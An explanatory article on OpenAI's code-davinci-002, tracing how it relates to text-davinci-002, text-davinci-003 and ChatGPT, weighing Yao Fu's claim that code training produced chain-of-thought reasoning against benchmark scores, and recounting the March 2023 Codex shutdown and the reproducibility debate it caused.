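# code-davinci-002 and the code-trained models behind GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

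## From GPT-3 to code-davinci-002 and ChatGPT, 2020–2022

code-davinci-002 was a language model that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released in March 2022. Programmers and researchers reached it through OpenAI's API, a service that takes in text from a program and returns the model's continuation. OpenAI had trained the model on ordinary text and computer code together, and presented it as a tool for completing code. Only months later did the company's documentation reveal that text-davinci-002, one of its main models for written English, was a tuned version of the code model, and that text-davinci-003 and the chat models came later in the same line. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it was withdrawing code-davinci-002.

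The model still gets attention because training on code may have given these models the ability to work through a problem in steps. The researcher Yao Fu, who in December 2022 traced how the models were derived from one another, proposed this explanation. Whether it is right depends partly on which model came from which and on what OpenAI changed at each stage.

### How developers train and prompt language models

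A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network, also called parameters) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Training pushes down the average loss per token:

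L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and xₜ is the token at position t. The lower the loss, the better the model predicted the text. A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, but it may also write more questions, since a list of questions is a plausible document.

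Base models can still do new tasks. If a prompt contains three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the most likely continuation is the fourth sentence's French translation. The model picks up the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Instruction tuning makes the examples unnecessary. The developer trains the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it does what the user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes a step further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that matters here. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers, and tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors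 ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the tuned model's weights to favour answers that scored well.

The team called the results InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, and they also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters to that GPT-3 model. However, the reinforcement learning step lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss only by mixing ordinary pretraining updates back in. Because a tuned model can be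 worse than its base model at some tasks, it is risky to judge a base model by its tuned versions.

Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example problem about tennis balls with only its final answer, the model incorrectly answered 27. When the example also showed the steps (5 balls, plus 2 cans of 3, so 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the right answer.

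The written steps seem to help the model reach the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Wei and colleagues tried having the model print a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it the extra computation without the content. They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did much better than asking for the answer outright. Writing the reasoning first helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them.

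### GPT-3 and Codex

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened the API the following month with four sizes of the base model, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The largest, davinci, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had not set out to teach GPT-3 programming, but early users inside the company found that it could write simple programs from a docstring, the short note at the top of a function describing what it should do.

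That observation led to Codex, OpenAI's family of code models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described the first of them in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In May 2020 they gathered 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They dropped files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 GB. They then took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and continued next-token training on this code for 100 billion tokens.

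To measure the result they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each, and counted a problem as solved only if the generated program passed its tests. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem Codex found at least one working program for 70.2%. (They drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations.)

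Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's knowledge of language to give their code models a head start, and compared models that began from GPT weights with models that did not. Models that began from GPT weights reached their final results faster, but those results were no better. The researchers thought this might be because the code dataset was so large.

The 12-billion-parameter model and code-davinci-002 are different models, although later papers often cite Chen and colleagues for code-davinci-002. GitHub Copilot ran on a separate production version, and the API got what the team called descendants of the models in the paper. In its Q&A for the API launch, OpenAI named two of these descendants, davinci-codex and cushman-codex, and described the training data as natural language and public source code from GitHub, but gave no sizes.

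### Two releases in 2022 and the name GPT-3.5

Alongside Codex, OpenAI offered versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions. The first was davinci-instruct-beta, which, according to *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023), OpenAI tuned on human demonstrations alone. For its successor, text-davinci-001, OpenAI also used model outputs that labellers had rated highly. Outsiders knew little about either line at first. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) excluded the instruct models because OpenAI had published no paper or technical documentation on them. Without a list of the training tasks, outside researchers could not tell whether a test task was new to the model.

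OpenAI released features for inserting and editing text on 15 March 2022, according to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. Alongside them, it introduced text-davinci-002 as the latest version of GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 as the latest version of Codex, which put the two new models in separate families. In the discussion under OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a user noticed that text-davinci-002 handled events after the start of the pandemic well, while text-davinci-001 did not, and asked whether the new model still had 175 billion parameters. The reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, confirmed additional training data up to June 2021 but declined to give the exact size of the dataset and did not address the parameter count.

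text-davinci-003 followed in late November 2022. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning this time, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, told readers what to expect of it: as The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quoted him, the model scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model underneath.

ChatGPT came out within days. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) described the RLHF recipe with a change in the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data recast as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and several rounds of PPO followed. OpenAI said in one sentence that ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. It did not name the model or mention code, and linked to another page for details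 of the series. The news site AIwire (2022) pointed out that OpenAI had never announced a GPT-3.5.

### The model index

The linked page was the "Model index for researchers", which OpenAI had added to its API documentation that autumn. OpenAI has since taken it down, but it survives in quotations and archived copies. OpenAI defined the GPT-3.5 series there as models trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". It listed code-davinci-002 as a base model good for pure code completion, text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model based on code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. In 2023 OpenAI added gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of its chat model, as an improvement on text-davinci-003.

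The index also distinguished two tuning methods, whose definitions *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. It called this method FeedME, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands to "Feedback Made Easy". It tuned text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model.

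FeedME and PPO both use human ratings, but in different ways. With FeedME, the developer collects a fixed set of excellent answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token, as in pretraining. The set excludes an answer that scored 3 out of 7, so the model learns nothing from it. With PPO, the model being trained writes the answers itself, and each one, good or bad, changes the weights according to its score. The training data therefore changes as the model does, which gives the model more room to drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

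| Model | Parent | Training method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (2020) | none | Pretraining | *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* |
| Codex research models, up to 12 billion parameters (2021) | GPT models | Further next-token training on 159 GB of Python | Chen and colleagues |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME | *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* |
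| code-davinci-002 (March 2022) | undisclosed; "descendant of GPT-3" | Pretraining on text and code | *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* |
| text-davinci-002 (March 2022) | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | "improvement on" text-davinci-002 | PPO | *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* |
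| ChatGPT (November 2022) | an unnamed GPT-3.5 model | Supervised tuning on dialogue, then PPO | OpenAI |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (March 2023) | "improvement on" text-davinci-003 | undisclosed; optimised for chat | OpenAI's model index |

The lower rows are less certain than the middle ones. In its index, OpenAI describes text-davinci-002 as "based on" code-davinci-002 but text-davinci-003 as an "improvement on" text-davinci-002, which may not mean that one was trained from the other. Researchers who used the index interpreted the phrase differently. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* describes text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with further training by RLHF. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) describes it as a model with similar pretraining that then went through RLHF, which would mean that it was not trained from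 text-davinci-002. OpenAI also cautioned in the index that models sharing a training method might differ in their data. Text-davinci-002 clearly descends from code-davinci-002, but the link from there to ChatGPT rests on OpenAI placing ChatGPT in the same series.

### What outsiders had got wrong

Before the index, the name GPT-3.5 was not public, and people outside OpenAI took text-davinci-002 for a tuned GPT-3. In the chain-of-thought paper, for example, Wei and colleagues tested five families of models. They listed text-davinci-002 under GPT-3, as "presumably" the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, and counted code-davinci-002 separately as Codex. OpenAI later said that text-davinci-002 was based on code-davinci-002. Comparing the two would therefore not have shown the effect of code training, because both had the same code training.

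A second mistake concerned how text-davinci-002 had been tuned. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 8 November 2022 by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in the model. When asked whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same answer every time, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the randomness of the sampling turned the text to nonsense before it became varied. janus called this mode collapse and attributed it to RLHF, and the paper's title originally included "due to RLHF".

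text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported hearing this from several credible sources and apologised for helping to spread the belief that it had. Over several months, janus had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none had objected. janus had also just found that OpenAI had said in a note in its announcement of the instruct models that the API versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" training method. Commenters then pointed to the newly released index, which listed the method as FeedME.

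The correction left open the possibility that RLHF was indirectly involved. Asked which models had written the top-rated samples, Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, FeedME could have reproduced their behavior. The later post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF.

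The index also showed that the original comparison was flawed, because janus had mostly compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, and the two differ in pretraining as well as tuning. code-davinci-002 was the right control. janus had tried it on at least one prompt, a simulated Python session for generating random numbers, where its answers were more evenly spread than text-davinci-002's. This suggests that the tuning caused the difference, but one prompt is weak evidence.

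The 2025 forum post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* treats the episode as a definite case of lying. One reply held that OpenAI had told no explicit lie, but that readers could easily come away believing text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT of the paper, and that the company had done little to correct them. Another commenter counted ten months of misleading silence, from the January 2022 announcement to an index the commenter dated to October. The exact month is unclear, because the commenters who called the index newly released were writing in November or later. The note in the announcement makes the charge of lying hard to sustain, but it was easy to overlook and did not explain what the other method was.

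### What OpenAI never published

Even with the index, important facts about code-davinci-002 are missing. OpenAI never gave its parameter count. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reports that OpenAI was asked about the training procedure, release date and size of the Codex models on its API and did not formally confirm any of them. The name suggests the same 175 billion parameters as davinci, and *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) offers some indirect support. It measured the average loss per token on Python files and Wikipedia pages. Codex did better than davinci on code (a loss of 0.46 against 0.63) and worse on text (2.71 against 2.25). The much smaller curie was far behind both, at 1.17 on code and 3.32 on text. The paper concluded that Codex and davinci had comparable capacity. The figures fit a model of davinci's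 size, but they would also fit a somewhat smaller one trained on more or better data. The code comparison is also weaker if the API model kept the extra tokens that Chen and colleagues had given Codex for runs of spaces, because the two models would then have split the same Python file into different tokens.

Sources disagree even about the context length, the number of tokens the model can process at once. *模型*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's 2023 documentation page on its models, lists code-davinci-002 at 4,000 tokens in the table of GPT-3.5 models and 8,000 in the table of Codex models.

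The share of code in the training data is also unknown. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* estimates that the GPT models were trained on at least 400 billion tokens of text, and that those descended from code-davinci-002 were also trained on at least 100 billion tokens of code. The code figure comes from the 2021 Codex paper, so it assumes that OpenAI used at least as much code for code-davinci-002 as for the 12-billion-parameter Codex model. Both figures are minimums, so they don't determine the ratio of code to text. The share is known for PaLM, Google's large model from 2022, whose pretraining data was 5% source code.

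OpenAI also did not reveal whether training began from GPT-3's weights. Its documentation called the Codex models descendants of GPT-3, which could refer to the weights or only to the design. The phrases "base model" and "a blend of text and code" sound more like a fresh pretraining run. According to the documentation, GPT-3's data ended in October 2019 and code-davinci-002's in June 2021. These dates, and what text-davinci-002 knew about the pandemic, suggest that OpenAI had added recent prose as well as code, which it could have done by continuing from GPT-3 or by starting again. In Chen and colleagues' 2021 experiments, starting from GPT-3 rather than from scratch made no difference to how well the finished model wrote Python. They did not report the same comparison for reasoning in English.

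## Yao Fu's account of where the abilities came from, December 2022

Yao Fu, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, started writing about OpenAI's models on 8 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, and published *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022) three days later. He and his co-authors, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot, did the work at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. They went through the models in order and tried to match each new ability to the training stage that produced it, so that they could help open-source developers reproduce GPT-3.5. Developers could tune an open copy of GPT-3 if it already had the abilities and tuning only brought them out, but otherwise they would have to pretrain a new model.

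Fu revised the essay as readers commented on it. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, a repost dated 5 February 2023, has the full text, with some of the old wording left next to the corrections.

### Which stage produced which ability

Fu and colleagues credited pretraining with GPT-3's fluency, world knowledge and in-context learning, though they could not explain why predicting the next token should lead to in-context learning. Instruction tuning taught the models to follow instructions, and once the training set was varied enough, they could also follow kinds of instruction they had never seen. RLHF made the answers longer and more balanced. It also taught the models to refuse improper questions and questions about events after their training data ended, and it gave ChatGPT the ability to hold a conversation.

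Fu and colleagues argued that tuning uses too little data to add new abilities to a model and instead unlocks ones it already has. OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT on about 77,000 prompts in total, and Google's instruction tuning of Flan-PaLM took only 0.4% of the computation used for pretraining. Developers, by contrast, train models on large amounts of code during pretraining, so code could have added abilities that GPT-3 lacked, and Fu and colleagues thought step-by-step reasoning might be one of them.

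They meant informal reasoning. In their view, GPT-3.5 could write a recipe or sketch a proof, where a vague step does little harm, but could not produce a strict proof. Fu had seen ChatGPT maintain that 3599 was prime while also giving its factorization as 59 × 61.

### The argument for code

Fu and colleagues saw instruction tuning and training on code as the two major differences between the original GPT-3 and the two "002" models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. The 002 models could do chain-of-thought reasoning, but the original GPT-3 could not. Neither could text-davinci-001, which had been through instruction tuning but presumably not code training. By elimination, they considered code the "number one suspect" for the source of the ability.

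Yao Fu and his co-authors also noted that PaLM, which had some code in its training data, could reason in steps, as could GitHub Copilot, supposedly a 12-billion-parameter model. They added that code models, including the small code-cushman-001, had done well on reasoning tests, and that code-davinci-002 had the best results on GSM8K. They thought the link between code training and reasoning made intuitive sense, since a procedural program solves a task one step at a time. Peter Liu of Google Brain suggested that code may also help models learn to use distant context, because a line of code may refer to a definition far above, while the next word of a sentence usually depends on the words just before it.

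Denny Zhou, who co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper, then corrected them, saying that text-davinci-001 could do chain-of-thought reasoning, just much worse than the later models. This weakens the argument considerably, because if a model without code training can reason in steps at all, code training is not necessary for such reasoning and at most explains why the later models were so much better at it.

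It is also likely that all of these models had seen some code. GPT-3 could already write simple programs, so its web data must have contained some. Fu and colleagues first described the older models as possibly trained for "code-only" or "text-only" purposes, but later changed "only" to "mainly".

### Checking the scores

For text-davinci-001, Fu and colleagues relied on the first version of the chain-of-thought paper. In the final version, Wei and colleagues give scores for several models, but not for text-davinci-001 or the original davinci, the two models on which the elimination depends. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved as of 2022.

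| Model | Answer only | With written steps | Code in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 | Yes, share undisclosed |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 | 5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 | Inherited from code-davinci-002 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | Presumably 5% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | Unclear |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | Presumably 5% |
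| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | Probably little |

The models with the largest gains all had code in their training data. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM also did twice as well with written steps as LaMDA, a Google dialogue model more than twice its size. That fits the code hypothesis, but the two models differed in many other ways. Google pretrained LaMDA on public dialogue and other web documents, according to *LaMDA* (2022), some of which may well have contained code.

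UL2 is a better test, because Google trained it only on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, as *UL2* (2022) explains. Writing out its steps raised its scores on all five arithmetic benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used, though never by more than about three points. It helped more on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, where UL2's score rose from 34.2% to 51.4%, and on joining the last letters of two names, where it rose from 0.6% to 18.8%. On StrategyQA, another commonsense test, the score fell from 59.0% to 53.3%. So a model trained on little code could benefit from writing out its steps. Its poor result on GSM8K is weak evidence about code either way, because UL2 was a small model and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which was presumably trained on code, did worse there when it wrote out its steps.

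Fu and colleagues cited the strong results of code models on HELM, the set of benchmarks introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. On GSM8K, one of those benchmarks, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%. No other model tested scored above 16%, including one with 530 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic. Neither size nor instruction tuning was enough by itself, which gives some support to the argument that training on code helped.

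The evidence from code-cushman-001 is weaker. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper from the open research collaboration BigCode, reports HELM's reasoning scores as of May 2023, and the table gives some of them in percent. OPT is Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, and T5 is an older Google model.

| Task | code-cushman-001 (12 billion) | T5 (11 billion) | OPT (175 billion) | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
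|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reasoning, abstract symbols | 34.1 | 19.6 | 22.5 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Synthetic reasoning, natural language | 16.4 | 10.1 | 24.8 | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| bAbI (questions about short stories) | 48.1 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Dyck (closing brackets correctly) | 45.1 | 34.7 | 49.4 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K | 4.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 56.8 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.9 | 0 | 6.5 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
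| MATH, with written steps | 7.2 | 0 | 2.6 | 43.3 | 44.9 |

code-cushman-001 did do well for its size. It beat OPT on four of the seven tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. But it solved only one GSM8K problem in twenty, and on MATH it did worse with written steps than without. That is hard to square with the claim that a 12-billion-parameter code model had acquired chain-of-thought reasoning.

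Fu and colleagues had proposed comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, as the best way to separate the effect of code from that of instruction tuning. Nobody had done this when they wrote. The HELM scores cover half of the comparison, and code-cushman-001 scores higher than T5 on all seven tests. However, T5 is a poor control because Google trained it to fill in missing passages, whereas GPT models learn to continue text, so the two models differ in much more than code.

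The essay drew on an earlier paper by the same team for code-davinci-002's lead on GSM8K. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) put long worked examples in the prompt, averaging nine steps compared with 3.4 in those written by Wei's team. They then sampled 50 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote among the longest ones. code-davinci-002 solved 66.6% of the problems with a single solution and 82.9% with the vote, just above the previous record of 82.3%. text-davinci-002 solved 55.4% and 72.6%. OpenAI was also letting people use code-davinci-002 for free, whereas running 200 problems through a paid model cost six to eight dollars, or up to 24 dollars with 50 solutions each.

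The record shows that code-davinci-002 was very good at reasoning, but a lead over its own tuned version reveals nothing about code.

### What else had changed

Fu and colleagues gave good reasons to think that their list of possible explanations was incomplete, which weakens an argument by elimination. They argued that OpenAI had very likely not built code-davinci-002 on the original GPT-3, citing its newer training data and longer context. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, and the new model 4,096, which they later corrected to 8,192. GPT models learn a separate vector for each position in the text, so a model trained on only 2,048 positions has no vector for the next one. OpenAI could have added positions and trained further, but they thought a different base model more likely. They also guessed that it was larger than GPT-3 and suggested it might use a mixture-of-experts design,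 in which only part of the network works on each token, so the model can grow without using more computation per token.

Any of these changes might have improved reasoning. Newer web data, for example, could have contained more worked solutions. Size is a particularly serious confound because Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of written steps grew steeply with model size. OpenAI made the changes together and published no intermediate versions, so outsiders could not separate their effects by testing the models through the API.

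To estimate how much code was involved, Fu and colleagues also divided the 159 GB of Python used for the 2021 Codex models by GPT-3's 570 GB of training data and got about 28%. This figure compares the datasets of two earlier models, so it is not the share of code in code-davinci-002's training data. Even if OpenAI had simply pooled those datasets, code would have made up 22% of the total (159 out of 729 GB).

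### Differences from OpenAI's model index

Fu and colleagues used OpenAI's model index but departed from it in places. OpenAI listed code-davinci-002 as a base model, while they thought it very likely that the company had also tuned it on instructions. They argued that because code-cushman-001 was weak on ordinary text and text-davinci-001 was weak at reasoning, a model that was good at both probably combined the two kinds of training. A better base model would explain those abilities equally well. If they were right about the tuning, their case for code would be weaker, because the model's reasoning ability could have come from the combination rather than from code alone.

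They also treated text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT as siblings, each tuned separately from code-davinci-002 with RLHF. The index's wording suggests a single line of descent but is loose enough to allow for siblings, and OpenAI added the chat model's entry only after the essay came out. The essay dates the 002 models to between April and July 2022, which is too late, as OpenAI had announced both in March.

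### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is OpenAI's term for the performance a model loses when developers tune it to behave as people want. Fu and colleagues argued that all the tuned descendants of code-davinci-002 had lost performance this way and could not beat it on many tasks. In their account, text-davinci-002 became better at tasks without examples but worse at learning from examples in the prompt. text-davinci-003 recovered some of that ability, perhaps because OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. ChatGPT lost nearly all of it in exchange for keeping track of a conversation. For the two newest models, they relied on users' general impressions, since both were less than a month old and ChatGPT was not yet on the API.

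This claim is easier to test than the one about code, because OpenAI had confirmed that text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002. In the results of Wei and colleagues, code-davinci-002 beat text-davinci-002 on all ten arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks used to test both models, with and without written steps. On GSM8K, its lead was 4 points when the models gave only an answer and 16 points when they wrote out their steps. The tuning seems to have done the most damage to step-by-step reasoning, the ability that made code-davinci-002 interesting. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports a similar impression from informal trials, in which code-davinci-002 reasoned more consistently than text-davinci-002.

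All those benchmark prompts contained examples, which suits a base model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* reports results with and without examples. On judging whether a laptop review was positive or negative about a particular feature, code-davinci-002 scored 92.9% without examples and text-davinci-002 scored 86.4%. With three examples, code-davinci-002 rose to 97.0% and text-davinci-002 fell to 85.4%. This supports the idea that tuning had weakened in-context learning, but not the idea that it had improved performance without examples, since the untuned model was ahead there too. However, the researchers ran code-davinci-002 on only 100 reviews, and text-davinci-002 did better than code-davinci-002 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and at working out what a pronoun refers to.

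text-davinci-003 came closer to the parent. In the HELM scores above, code-davinci-002 leads it on five tests out of seven, mostly by a few points, and trails on synthetic reasoning in natural language and on MATH with written steps.

### How sure the authors were, and how the essay spread

Fu and colleagues described their observations as correlations, wrote that there was "no hard evidence" that code caused the models' reasoning, and called the source of that reasoning an open research problem. In a list of frequently asked questions, they graded their main claims. They concluded, citing at least four papers, that instruction tuning lets models handle unseen tasks. They called it a strong hypothesis that this tuning unlocks abilities. They "tend to believe" the hypothesis that reasoning comes from code, meaning the evidence was positive but not strong enough. They called the larger base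 model an educated guess.

The essay soon reached other researchers. Fu's page linked to a Chinese version and a PDF, and a reader published *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*. Chenghao Yang at the University of Chicago based the slides *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models* mostly on Fu's post. By May 2023, the BigCode community had offered a similar explanation for its own model, StarCoderBase. The 15.5-billion-parameter model did better than most larger open models on HELM's reasoning tests, and its developers speculated in *StarCoder* that the mix of code and natural language in its training data had contributed.

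Fu last edited the essay on 16 May 2023. The February repost already includes Zhou's correction and the graded list, and still gives code as the likely source of complex reasoning.

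## The three-day shutdown notice of March 2023 and what followed

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed users of the Codex API that it would end support for the service that Thursday. The notice covered code-davinci-002, its predecessor code-davinci-001 and two smaller models, code-cushman-001 and code-cushman-002. Developers pasted the email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In the email, OpenAI noted that Codex had been a free, limited beta since 2021, cited its newest GPT-3.5 models' progress at coding, and urged everyone to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the chat model it had added to the API at the start of the month. It conceded that the change might be "temporarily inconvenient".

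### The protests and the partial reversal

Some developers could not simply change the model name in their code. One forum member had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which fit within code-davinci-002's limit (8,012, according to the member) but exceeded GPT-3.5-Turbo's limit of 4,096. Another had built a product around prompts that worked with Codex, and found that neither GPT-3.5-Turbo nor text-davinci-003 could do the same task. A third missed the insert mode, in which a model fills a gap in existing code. Others were happy with the change, including one who preferred the chat format because it made it harder for users to insert text that overrode the developer's instructions.

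Researchers had favoured code-davinci-002 because it was free and led the GPT-3.5 series on reasoning benchmarks. On Twitter, jkronand (2023) described a nearly finished tutorial, run entirely on code-davinci-002, that worked through recent prompting papers and combined their methods to reach high scores on GSM8K. jkronand expected that academics with half-finished papers had "just got an early deadline".

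The notice also worried people who had never depended on Codex. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called it a "major strategic misstep" that shook confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing. A forum member who was fine-tuning curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, asked what would happen if OpenAI withdrew that too. Another doubted that OpenAI would do so without a way to transfer the training. In July OpenAI announced that it would retire curie the following January. In August it added that existing fine-tuned versions would stop working and developers would have to train new ones.

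OpenAI soon reversed the decision for researchers, but not for commercial developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not realised "how much people liked this model" and would keep supporting it for researchers, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, a company spokesperson, said on Twitter that people could get access through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

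### Why Kapoor and Narayanan wanted the exact model

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case against the withdrawal in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on AI Snake Oil. They argued that small changes to a model can have large effects on results, so reproducing an experiment requires the model used in the original. If a second team gets a different result on a newer model, it cannot tell without the old one whether the original paper was wrong or the two models behave differently.

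Wei and colleagues, for example, tested chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K with a prompt written as one continuous document of solved problems ending in a new problem, a format that suits a base model. They found that code-davinci-002 scored 63.1% when the examples showed worked steps, compared with 19.7% when the examples gave only answers.

GPT-3.5-Turbo takes its input as a series of messages, each labelled with its speaker. OpenAI had trained it to reply helpfully, so it might explain its working even when the examples contain only answers. That would raise the lower score and shrink the gap, even if Wei and colleagues had made no mistake. One forum member suggested presenting each example as a user message and an assistant reply, which helps with the format but doesn't remove the effects of the training.

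Tuning can change a model's results even when the prompt format stays the same. text-davinci-002, the tuned version of code-davinci-002, took the same kind of prompt, but a researcher with access only to the tuned model would have scored 16 points below code-davinci-002's published result, with no way to find out why.

To estimate how much research was at risk, Kapoor and Narayanan searched the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv for abstracts written after August 2021 that contained the word "Codex". They found 96. They considered this an undercount because it left out unfinished papers and papers published elsewhere. It also leaves out papers that name the model only in the main text, including the chain-of-thought paper. But an abstract can mention Codex in a paper that didn't use it, and the name covered several models. The search supports a figure of around a hundred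 papers, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan wrote elsewhere in the article that "hundreds" would no longer be reproducible.

They were also dissatisfied with the researcher programme. Applicants filled in a form and OpenAI decided whom to accept, but it had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people it would accept. It offered access only "for a limited period of time", which it did not specify. A reader who wanted to check a paper a few years later could not count on getting access.

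Their argument is strongest for exact scores and for claims about code-davinci-002 itself. Many of the papers sought to establish broader claims about prompting, which researchers can test on other models. Wei and colleagues had already found that written steps helped in several model families, so that conclusion does not depend on OpenAI keeping one model online. The evidence is much weaker for a technique that was tried only on code-davinci-002.

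### The case for OpenAI

Kilpatrick defended the decision by saying that Codex had been free, in limited beta and under heavy rate limits from the start, and he distinguished it from the models OpenAI made widely available. Users of a beta should expect it to change or end, and OpenAI had not promised to keep this one running. Serving a large model also ties up expensive hardware, even when few people use it. OpenAI said in its email that dropping Codex would let it invest more in its latest models. One person who replied to jkronand similarly argued that companies can support a product only for so long.

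These are good reasons to retire a model eventually, but they do not explain why users got only three days' notice. OpenAI could have announced months ahead that the beta would end, or charged for access, as it did for davinci. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that software companies usually give months or even years of notice.

Another reply to jkronand blamed the researchers for building their work on someone else's closed product. This is a fair criticism, and jkronand accepted some of it, noting that OpenAI warned that its models could change over time. Even uninterrupted access might therefore not have guaranteed identical results. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommended open models, such as BLOOM, which researchers can download and keep. But this advice would have been hard to follow for anyone studying reasoning in 2022, because no open model in the HELM tests came close to code-davinci-002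 on GSM8K.

### How long the models lasted

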